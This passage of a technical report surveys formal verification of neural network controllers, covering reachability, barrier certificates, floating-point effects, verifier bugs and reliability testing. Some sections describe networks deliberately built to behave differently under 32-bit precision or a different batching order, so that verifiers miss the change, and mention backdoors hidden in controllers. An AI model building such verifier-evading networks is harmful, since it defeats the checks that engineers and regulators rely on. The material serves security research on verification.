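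Small systems can also be hard to verify. In the docking problem, a spacecraft with four state variables approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated approaches look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes" over the 40 seconds, and no tool has solved the problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Balancing a pole on a cart also involves four state variables, but the controller issues 50 commands per second for ten seconds, so the excess can build up over 500 steps. CORA solved that problem only after the range of each starting value was cut to 40 percent of its original size.

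The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. Two networks learned to drive a robot around an obstacle, one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by training on whole sets of nearby states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

Whether a network meets a requirement can also depend on the timing of its commands, so analysing the network alone is not enough. Three tools verified a pendulum whose controller issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that update continuously, and it showed that the same network breaks the requirement under continuous updates.

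### Working backwards from a collision

A verifier can work backward from the unsafe states, rather than forward from the initial ones, to find which earlier states lead to them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this for the collision avoidance networks. Its model uses all 45 networks and has eight state variables, which are the positions and velocities of two aircraft in the horizontal plane. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation.

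Bak and Tran avoided having to bound the networks by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Each network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can run it on every one. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, the verifier calculates which states could have led there one second earlier, runs the networks on them, and discards every state in which the networks would have given a different advisory. It repeats this second by second, and if no states remain, the piece is unreachable. If the verifier gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

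The program usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, and the original networks failed too. In one encounter, the intruder is catching up from behind and the other aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the networks' advisory turns that aircraft back into the path. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

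These results come from a model that favours the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The results show how little the 1.5 million simulated encounters and the proofs about single advisories had ruled out, but they concern an early prototype and so do not show that the present ACAS Xu system is unsafe.

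Random simulation on Bak and Tran's model finds some of the failures. A batch of 1.5 million random encounters contains about 17 near collisions when both aircraft stay at the same altitude, but only 0.07 on average when they start at different altitudes and converge, so most batches of the second kind contain none. In 150 million encounters of the second kind, no near collision involved an own aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a near collision at 964 feet per second. An adversary who controlled the intruder would need to know only one such encounter.

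Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks, which read unrounded values. Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the product, since it would probably reduce performance only slightly and would make the network behave like a large lookup table without the need to store one.

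Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a method from optimal control, also works backwards. It calculates a value V for every state, which is the closest that the system will come to failure if everything uncertain turns out as badly as possible:

V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)), over all times τ from t to the end and over all possible errors and disturbances

Here l(x) measures the distance to failure, which for the braking car is d. If V is positive, the car stops short of the obstacle even in the worst case. If V is zero or negative, some combination of errors leads to a collision.

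*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends the method to controllers that misperceive their state. It treats the controller as part of the plant, so the only inputs left are the disturbance and the perception error e, and the controller issues π(x + e) instead of π(x). When the controller is a neural network, a network verifier first bounds the commands the network could give for any allowed error. This keeps the analysis sound, although it may reject a safe controller. One case study is a taxiing aircraft whose state consists of its distance along the runway, its deviation from the centreline and its heading. A network estimates the deviation and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera.

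The method has an advantage for security because it covers every error within a set limit, including those an attacker chooses. If it proves the braking car safe for distance readings that are wrong by up to one metre, an attacker who can shift the readings by up to a metre still cannot cause a collision. For a camera, however, engineers have to justify the limit on the error, and a painted mark on the runway might cause a larger error than any they had measured. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis also takes a lot of computation. Programs usually calculate V on a grid, and with 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and 12 need 10²⁴.

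### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Most reachability proofs cover a fixed period, such as the quadrotor's five seconds. A certificate can cover all future time with a condition on a single step. Below, g(x) = f(x, π(x)) is the closed loop's next state after x.

A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state x*, such as a drone hovering in place. Li and colleagues give the conditions for a function V on a region B around the target:

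V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in B

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in B except x*

V falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling down the side of a bowl, and can come to rest only at the bottom. This argument holds only while the state stays in B, so engineers also have to show that the state can't leave B.

Stability is different from safety. A drone that flies through a wall on its way to a perfect hover satisfies a Lyapunov function whose designer left out the wall. A barrier certificate deals with safety directly. It is a function h that satisfies three conditions:

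h(x) > 0 for every starting state x

h(x) ≤ 0 for every unsafe state x

if h(x) > 0, then h(g(x)) > 0

The system starts on the positive side and no step can take it out of it, so it never enters an unsafe state. The third condition covers every state on the positive side, so nothing accumulates from step to step.

For the braking car, engineers can write the barrier down. If a is the greatest braking available, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so

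h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. Suppose the network brakes at u for one step and the car travels s metres in that time. Substituting the two equations of motion gives

h′ = h − (1 − u/a)s

Each metre travelled therefore reduces h by the fraction of the available braking that the network leaves unused. Full braking keeps h constant. The car from the start of the report, 30 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, has h = 30 − 25 = 5 metres. Half a second without braking takes it 10 metres further, and h falls to −5 metres. A negative h means that the car will crash, even though it is still 20 metres from the obstacle.

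The formula also shows how much freedom a controller has. In a step of length Δt the car travels at most vΔt metres. While h is larger than vΔt, the network may apply any amount of braking, including none, as long as it doesn't accelerate. Once h is vΔt or less, it must brake fully. At 20 metres per second, with a new command every tenth of a second, full braking must begin by the time the car is 27 metres away. Since a network is unlikely to output exactly 8, a designer could calculate h with a = 7.5 and require at least that much braking.

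### Training a certificate with the controller

Few machines have a barrier as simple as this, so researchers often train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Li and colleagues describe a common procedure. The training program adjusts the controller and the certificate together and penalises them wherever a sampled state violates the conditions. A verifier then searches the entire region for violations, including the states between the samples. If it finds a state that violates the conditions, the program adds that state to the training data and resumes training. The procedure ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain, which may never happen.

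The final check of a certificate does not depend on the method used to find it. A supplier could deliver a controller with a certificate, and the buyer could verify them with its own tools, without trusting the supplier's data, staff or training software. This gives the buyer assurance about the property the certificate covers that development records do not provide.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, put the verifier's bounds into the training itself. Their certificate proves contraction, which means that trajectories from different starting states draw closer together. A drone with this property returns to its planned path after a disturbance. The certificate is a matrix M(x), produced by a neural network, that defines how to measure distance near each state. If J(x) contains the derivatives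 of the closed loop's motion and Ṁ(x) is the rate at which M changes along that motion, the condition is

M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) + 2cM(x) ⪯ 0

where "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), provided that they, and the shortest path between them, stay in the certified region.

The example is a quadrotor whose state is described by ten numbers. The bounds give a range for each of the 100 entries of a matrix, and checking every combination of extremes would take more than 10³⁰ calculations. A known theorem about such matrices reduces this to 1,024. The program started with a small region and enlarged it whenever the proof succeeded. After 644 seconds, it had produced a controller and a certificate covering positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees.

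The guarantee is fairly weak. The rate c is only 0.1 per second, and M may vary enough that an ordinary measure of the deviation could grow about sevenfold before it has to shrink. Harapanahalli and colleagues have not limited the drone's commands to what real motors can deliver. They also have not yet proved that the drone stays in the certified region, and in simulation some trajectories left it and came back.

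### Dividing the proof between the machine and the network

The rule for the braking car states what any controller must do, whether or not it is a neural network. The proof that the rule prevents collisions uses only the equations of motion. Control engineers call such a rule a control envelope. For each state, it gives the set of commands that keep the system safe.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this into a general method called VerSAILLE. It begins with an envelope that somebody has proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The method then derives a specification for the network, which requires the network to choose a command inside the envelope in every state that the safety proof covers. For the car, the specification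 would be

if 0 < h(d, v) ≤ vΔt, then π(d, v) = a

together with the requirement that the network never accelerates. A network verifier checks this one input region at a time, without calculating any trajectories. A network that passes inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues tried the method on a version of ACAS that advises pilots to climb or descend. They proved unlimited safety in some scenarios, and in the unsafe ones they obtained a complete list of the regions where the network fails.

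The method also lets control engineers reuse decades of existing proofs. But Teuber and colleagues joined the two halves by hand, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out, so nothing checked automatically that both halves refer to the same property. Daggitt and colleagues write the property once, in a language called Vehicle, and translate it both for the network verifier and for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their main example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The car never leaves the road if the network satisfies

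|π(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever the present reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. A network verifier can handle a linear condition on two inputs easily, and the proof assistant does the rest.

Vancomycert, the drug-dosing system described earlier, has the same structure. Sirman and colleagues use the proof assistant Rocq to extend the verified limit on one dose to any number of doses. Suppose the concentration is safe when the network chooses a dose. Doses are far enough apart that every earlier one has passed its peak, so its contribution can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the room left below the safe limit, so the concentration is still safe when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies again. The proof covers a range of patients because it represents the body's rates of absorbing and eliminating the drug as symbols instead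 of fixed numbers.

However, the theorem counts only the drug from the network's own doses and omits any that was already in the patient's blood at the start. The same argument would probably cover this leftover drug, since it also declines. The Rocq proof also assumes that the network verifier's result is correct, so a bug in that verifier could invalidate the whole proof. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they wanted only to show that the proof was possible.

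Dividing the proof in this way takes skill, because someone has to find a condition on the network that is strong enough to guarantee safety and simple enough for a verifier to check. For some systems, no such condition may exist.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a network that has failed verification can change its behaviour everywhere, including in states where it was safe. Forbidding only the last command before a collision may be too late to prevent it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that looks for the latest point at which a different command would still help. When the reachable set touches an unsafe state, the program tries other commands at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and tries again. It also records the states from which it has found no escape, to avoid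 them later.

The method works only with a controller that divides the states into cells and gives one fixed command in each. Kresse and colleagues used networks that are trained in the ordinary way but can be converted exactly into digital circuits. A repair is then a small additional circuit that corrects the command in certain cells.

The repair program was tested on five controllers for a car that approaches a slower one. All five failed verification before the repair and were provably safe for unlimited time after it. When the program was given the states that were already lost, repair and verification took about 2 seconds and changed 8 percent of the cells. When it was given only the rule that the cars must not touch, they took 19 seconds and changed 13 percent. The changes were mostly along the edge of the lost states, which is the curve h = 0 in the braking example. Retraining the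 same kind of controller on its failures also led to a proof but changed 97 percent of the cells. A different retraining method, given only the rule that the cars must not touch, produced no controller that was safe in every simulation.

A small repair keeps more of the existing test results valid, because they still apply wherever the repaired controller gives the same commands as the old one. Engineers would have to check, though, whether the car now reaches different states.

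In another experiment, a small vehicle showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The program repaired it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the repaired vehicle has a proof that the original lacks. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the violation was real but too rare to appear in the simulations, or existed only in the verifier's overestimate.

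### The size of system within reach

| Study | System | Numbers in the state | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues | Car approaching a slower car | 2 | Safe for unlimited time after repair | 2 to 19 seconds |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Spacecraft docking | 4 | No answer | CORA stopped after 95 seconds |
| Bak and Tran | Two aircraft, ACAS Xu | 8 | Unsafe | Usually under 1 minute |
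| Bak and Tran | The same, with a fast own aircraft and rounded inputs | 8 | Safe | 32 minutes |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Trajectories converge within a region | 644 seconds, including training |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Quadrotor | 12 | Reaches its altitude within 5 seconds | 33 seconds to 58 minutes |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Simplified aeroplane | 12 | Breaks the requirement | 2 to 7 seconds |

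Twelve numbers are enough to describe one rigid body in flight: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. This works fairly well for a small drone, but an airliner with flexible wings, slow-responding engines and other traffic nearby needs many more. The networks in the competition are also small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, whereas verifiers have proved some properties of single networks with more than 100 million parameters. Progress is slow. The tools in ARCH-COMP solved almost exactly the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, on the same 12 systems and the same hardware, although JuliaReach became much faster.

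A proof over a few seconds extends to all time if the verifier can show that the reachable set after some step lies entirely inside the set from the step before, because the system can then never reach anything new. Kresse and colleagues used this method to prove guarantees for the car with no time limit, but the quadrotor proofs in ARCH-COMP stop at five seconds.

The set of starting states is harder to extend. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor starts within 40 centimetres of a reference point, moving slowly, perfectly level and not rotating. The proof therefore does not cover a drone that a gust tilts before the controller takes over, or a backdoor that an attacker has hidden in the network and set to trigger when the drone starts tilted.

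## What a proof leaves out once the network is deployed

A theorem explicitly includes its time limit and starting states. Other limits are harder to see because they arise when the network, which the proof treats as a mathematical function, is deployed on a machine. On a drone, the network is a program that runs on a particular chip, reads imperfect sensors and drives real motors.

### Rounding and the order of operations

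Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x/(|x| + 1), a function some networks apply at each neuron. In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relied on the function never falling would therefore not hold on the chip.

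Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order on each run. Manino and colleagues point out that the standard file formats for networks, which verifiers read, leave out most such details.

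Even counterexamples depend on the software that runs the network. For the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues reran every counterexample with fixed versions of the same software. They concede that this makes the verdicts reproducible, but that verdicts on cases extremely close to a property's boundary may not hold for all implementations.

These effects are usually tiny in a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a program that certifies image classifiers. The program calculates the margin m by which the winning class beats a rival, and a limit L on how much that margin can change per unit of change in the image. It certifies that no change of size ε or less can alter the answer if

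m > L·ε

for every rival. Other researchers had proved the program correct, and it calculates in exact arithmetic. Murray still found false certificates on three ordinary classifiers, because the classifiers themselves round. But these involved changes of at most about two millionths, far too small to matter in practice. At the sizes of change that users normally ask about, a search of the test images found no false certificates.

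Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, which lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The program still issued certificates, and the search found that at least 24, 204 and 370 of them were false on the three classifiers. Rounding is therefore mainly a security problem. In an honestly trained braking network, it might change the commanded deceleration by a millionth of a metre per second squared, which is too little for any brake to reproduce, but a dishonest supplier could make the effect much larger.

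### Networks that change after verification

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested verifiers on the kind of network such a supplier might build. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. They made five versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each designed to behave differently in different computing environments. They ran the versions at two levels of numerical precision and in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images.

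One version classified 98 percent of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers but 0.1 percent with 32-bit numbers. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 98 percent when it processed images in batches of ten but 0.1 percent when it processed them one at a time. The weights were the same in each case, so comparing the delivered file with the verified one would not have revealed the problem.

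Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks with 100 images each. All ten missed the change that depended on precision. On the three versions sensitive to the order of operations, none missed the easiest, six missed the second and all ten missed the hardest. In most of these failures, the verifier reported that between 94 and 97 of the 100 images were safe, the same as for the original network.

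The hardest version's bad behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments, so a defender of the verifiers could say that they had missed nothing real. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can easily list every order of operations a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. The failure on precision is harder to excuse, because engineers often switch from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers when they deploy a network.

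Szász and colleagues also say their alterations are "quite obvious to detect", because they wanted to prove a theoretical point and made little effort to hide them. They believe less obvious versions are possible. An engineer who both ran a verifier and inspected the weights would probably have caught these five.

Many chips use even shorter numbers, of 16 or 8 bits, to save time and memory. Converting a network to these numbers, called quantisation, increases the rounding errors. A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one, and aviation's rule that the implemented model must preserve the trained one is difficult to satisfy with tests alone. Fixed-point numbers, which keep the same number of digits after the point, may help. Szász and colleagues note that the rounding error of fixed-point numbers has a known limit, which a verifier could include in its calculation.

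### Bugs in the verifier

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests the verifiers themselves for bugs. It contains 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples that the usual search methods fail to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must contain a bug. The tests revealed bugs in three of the best-known tools: alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In one mode, alpha-beta-CROWN reported proofs of ten false properties.

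The bug in alpha-beta-CROWN also affected NeuralSAT, because both tools used the same library to calculate bounds. The library gave wrong bounds without warning when an assumption in its code about one type of layer was false. Its developers have since fixed the bug. An engineer who used one tool to check the other's proof would have gained false confidence. A second tool is therefore a useful check only if it shares little code with the first.

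Developers could try to prove the verifier itself correct, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this "close to infeasible" for a mature tool. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), Davis, Sha and colleagues verified one core component of the verifier VeRAPAk, the part that divides up the input region. Even that required special techniques to keep the proof program from running out of resources.

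### The plant and the sensors

Errors in the model of the machine can be far larger than rounding errors. If worn brakes slow the car from the barrier example at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle 30 metres ahead, although its certificate gives a margin of 5 metres.

The vancomycin controller depends on a much less certain model. Sirman and colleagues represent the body as a single volume of fluid because this is easier to verify than the more accurate models available. Their training simulator adjusts this volume for age and weight, but the verified property uses a fixed value because the adjustment would make the property nonlinear. If a patient's real volume is 20 percent smaller than the value in the proof, each dose raises the concentration 25 percent more than the proof assumes.

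The model also represents vancomycin as a drug that patients swallow and absorb into the blood. For serious infections, doctors normally give it through a drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues present the system as a case study in verification, so the mismatch does not undermine their method. But a hospital could not rely on the theorem without a new model and proof.

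Sensor errors can use up a safety margin just as quickly. In the crosswind example of Daggitt and colleagues, the equations of motion and the condition on the network together give the car's next position, measured from the centre of the road:

p = Δw − 2e₀ + e₁ + δ

Here Δw is the latest change in the wind (at most 1), e₀ and e₁ are the errors (at most 0.25 each) in the present and previous position readings, x₀ and x₁, and δ is the network's deviation from the steering formula −2x₀ + x₁ (less than 1.25). The car therefore stays less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 units from the centre, and the road ends at 3. If the errors can reach 0.3, the limit rises to 3.15 and the proof no longer guarantees that the car stays on the road. An attacker who can shift the readings by that much can void the guarantee without altering the network.

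### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

The most direct reply to the rounding problem is to include rounding in the proof. Murray does this by adding a term to the certificate:

m > L·ε + E

E is a proved limit on how much rounding can reduce the margin anywhere within distance ε of the image. The new program rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes only milliseconds per input, but it certifies fewer inputs than a program that ignores rounding. Measuring a particular network's rounding errors beforehand, by running it at higher precision, lets the program certify some of the inputs it would otherwise miss.

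| Classification task | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

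The program certified nothing with 16-bit numbers. None of the networks is a controller, but the physics network, which takes 28 measurements as input, is the closest to one. The method still assumes that the chip rounds each operation in the standard way, so it does not cover chips that merge several operations into one or use their own routines. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

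Another approach is to verify the code that the machine will run. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, whose correct verdicts were already known. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even a successful proof of the code would depend on assumptions about the mathematical library it calls.

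Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in a deterministic environment, which always performs the same operations in the same order. A verifier that followed this order, with the same precision and rounding, would be sound in practice. The network would run more slowly, because processors are faster when they can reorder operations, and the approach would take more engineering work. Any update to the chip or its software that changed the order would require a new proof.

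### Proofs that another program can check

A different remedy exists for verifier bugs: a verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate as a tree that reproduces the verifier's search. Each branch is a case split, and each end point is a case the verifier found to be impossible.

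For each impossible case, the certificate lists multipliers for the constraints that make them add up to a contradiction. Suppose a case requires x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.7 and y ≥ 0.6. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.3, which contradicts the first. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, though finding them may take a long search. If rounding in the verifier led to a wrong conclusion, the check fails for that case. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) proposes giving such cases to a slower solver that uses sound arithmetic.

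Engineers then have to trust the checker. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and itself used floating-point numbers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement with formal guarantees, including proofs of the mathematics behind it. An earlier account of that work, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), reports that verified data structures slow the checker down, and that users can save time by accepting parts of a proof unchecked, which weakens the assurance. Few verifiers produce certificates that a checker could examine.

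A correct certificate can also describe a different network from the one deployed. It usually proves a property of the network in exact arithmetic, so checking it would not reveal misbehavior that appears only after rounding, as in the classifiers that Murray altered.

Theorem-prover integration, as in the crosswind and vancomycin examples, helps with a different part of the gap. Engineers must write down their assumptions about the plant and sensors, and the prover checks that the system-level property follows from those assumptions and the network's property. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that this is time-consuming, which limits its appeal to industry. Their proof still depends on the network verifier being correct, although similar tools can already replay some solvers' results inside a proof assistant.

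Translating a property for the verifier can also create new requirements for the device. The verifier in the vancomycin study could not handle strict inequalities, so the team rewrote the property. When the concentration is close to the limit, the new version allows the network to choose a very small dose, which the proof counts as zero. A real device would have to withhold those doses. A theorem prover cannot confirm that it does, or that a patient's body or a gust of wind behaves as the equations assume, so engineers have to establish both by measurement.

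### Matching the machine to the model

Engineers can also compare the deployed network's outputs with those of the verified model. The strictest test would require the results to match to the last digit, but *TAO* (2025) reports that systems which make this possible substantially reduce performance and require substantial engineering work. It proposes accepting small differences instead, with a tolerance for each operation based on the rules of floating-point arithmetic and on measured errors. When two parties disagree about a result, the method traces the dispute to a single operation that they can check with little computation.

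This would expose a supplier who had installed a different network, or a chip that calculated incorrectly. But it covers only the computations that someone checks, and a network designed to react to rounding might stay within the tolerance at every operation and still give a different final answer. For a controller, engineers would also need a proved limit on how much rounding can change the final command. If rounding can reduce the braking command by at most 0.01 metres per second squared, proving that the exact network always commands at least 7.51 ensures that the deployed one commands at least 7.5.

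## Testing, simulation and the record in service

When engineers drive the finished car towards an obstacle, the test includes everything that a proof about equations can leave out, such as rounding on the chip, a noisy distance sensor and worn brakes. But the test covers only the stops they carried out. Statistics can extend the result to untried stops, but the amount of testing required rises steeply as the tolerated failure rate falls.

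### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in any hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it completes n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen no failure can reject, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would make this chance smaller than 0.05. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

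because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a claim of at most three failures per thousand hours. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about conventional programs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. With one copy on test, the wait is 1.14 million years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. They add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

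Developers also repair the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

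Another idea is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three networks trained on the same recorded stops would probably share weaknesses too.

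IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The target is easier to meet for cars, because people crash fairly often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND research report *Driving to Safety*, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To measure its rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to record 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred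 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than the human one.

### When the hours are not independent

The 3/n formula assumes that each hour is an independent sample of service conditions, which is rarely true of a controller's hours. The braking network reads its sensors ten times per second, but consecutive readings are nearly identical, so the readings from one stop are not separate trials. The sensible unit is a whole stop or journey.

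Journeys can also depend on each other. Suppose a hundred cars use a network that fails only on ice, and together drive 100,000 hours in a dry summer. The formula gives a limit of three failures per 100,000 hours, but that limit doesn't apply to winter driving because all the hours were driven in summer. All hundred cars could fail on the first icy morning, because they run the same weights and meet the same weather.

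Retraining a controller changes the function it computes, so strictly the count of failure-free hours starts again at zero. Engineers who carry the old hours over are assuming that retraining did no harm, and they need other evidence to support that assumption. Butler and Finelli also assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and note that a system whose failure probability varied during a mission would need even more testing.

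### Searching for a failure

Engineers can get more from each test by choosing it deliberately. In falsification, they give every simulated run a score for how close it came to failure and let an optimisation program look for the lowest score. For the braking car, the score could be the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run:

ρ = min d(t), over all times t in the run

The program varies the starting speed, the road surface and the sensor errors, keeps the changes that lower ρ, and tries again. If ρ reaches zero, it has found a counterexample, a complete trajectory that ends in a collision. If the search finds nothing, engineers cannot conclude that the car is safe, because the program may have settled on a near miss and never tried the conditions that lead to a collision.

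*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines this search with reachability. A control program with k branches can follow kᴴ paths in H steps, so three branches and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion paths. RampoNN groups the paths, bounds each group's safety score, and discards the groups it can prove safe. The falsifier then searches only the rest. On a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search by up to 98.27 percent. If that figure is the share of time saved, the search became almost sixty times as fast.

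Both of these controllers were conventional code, and the neural network in RampoNN represented the plant. Tsujio and colleagues assume a known limit on how much this network differs from the real machine. The method could help with learned controllers only if engineers could group the controllers' behaviour in some way, since a neural network doesn't have a handful of readable branches.

Falsification often finds absurd failures. The braking car will crash if its sensor overstates the distance by 20 metres at every reading, but that may practically never happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. If wₖ is the disturbance at step k, such as a sensor error or a gust, the program tries to maximise

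log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(w_H)

among the sequences that end in a collision. Engineers often use reinforcement learning for the search and reward the program for failures that need only ordinary bad luck. On the braking car it might find a damp road, a slightly late reading and an obstacle just beyond a bend. This too produces a counterexample, with a measure of how plausible it is, but no overall failure rate, since thousands of less likely failures could add up to more than the likeliest one. Its ranking also suits safety better than security. An attacker has no reason to prefer disturbances that occur often in nature.

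### Estimating how often failures happen

To estimate a failure probability p to within about 10 percent by plain random simulation, engineers need roughly 100/p runs, enough to see about a hundred failures. Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulator and correcting the estimate afterwards.

The usual correction is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of condition x in service and g(x) its probability in the simulator. The estimate from N runs is

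p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose one stop in 100,000 takes place on a wet road with worn brakes. Engineers simulate 10,000 such stops, and the car hits the obstacle in 200 of them, or 2 percent. These conditions contribute 0.02 × 0.00001 collisions per stop, or two per ten million stops. If the engineers had simulated stops at random, they would have needed five million, on average, to see one such collision.

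The resulting estimate depends on f. If worn brakes on wet roads are ten times as common as the engineers believe, they contribute ten times as much to the failure rate as estimated. The error is more serious if the simulator never produces a condition that causes failures, because the estimate then omits those failures and the engineers cannot detect the omission from the spread of the results.

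A related method, called splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. The simulator first finds runs that bring the car within ten metres of the obstacle, restarts many copies from there, keeps those that get within five metres, and so on. If there are nine stages and one run in ten passes each stage, the probability of failure is one in a billion, and a few thousand runs can be enough to estimate it. Splitting works when failures develop gradually. It doesn't help when a network behaves perfectly until one exact input appears, because there are no intermediate stages.

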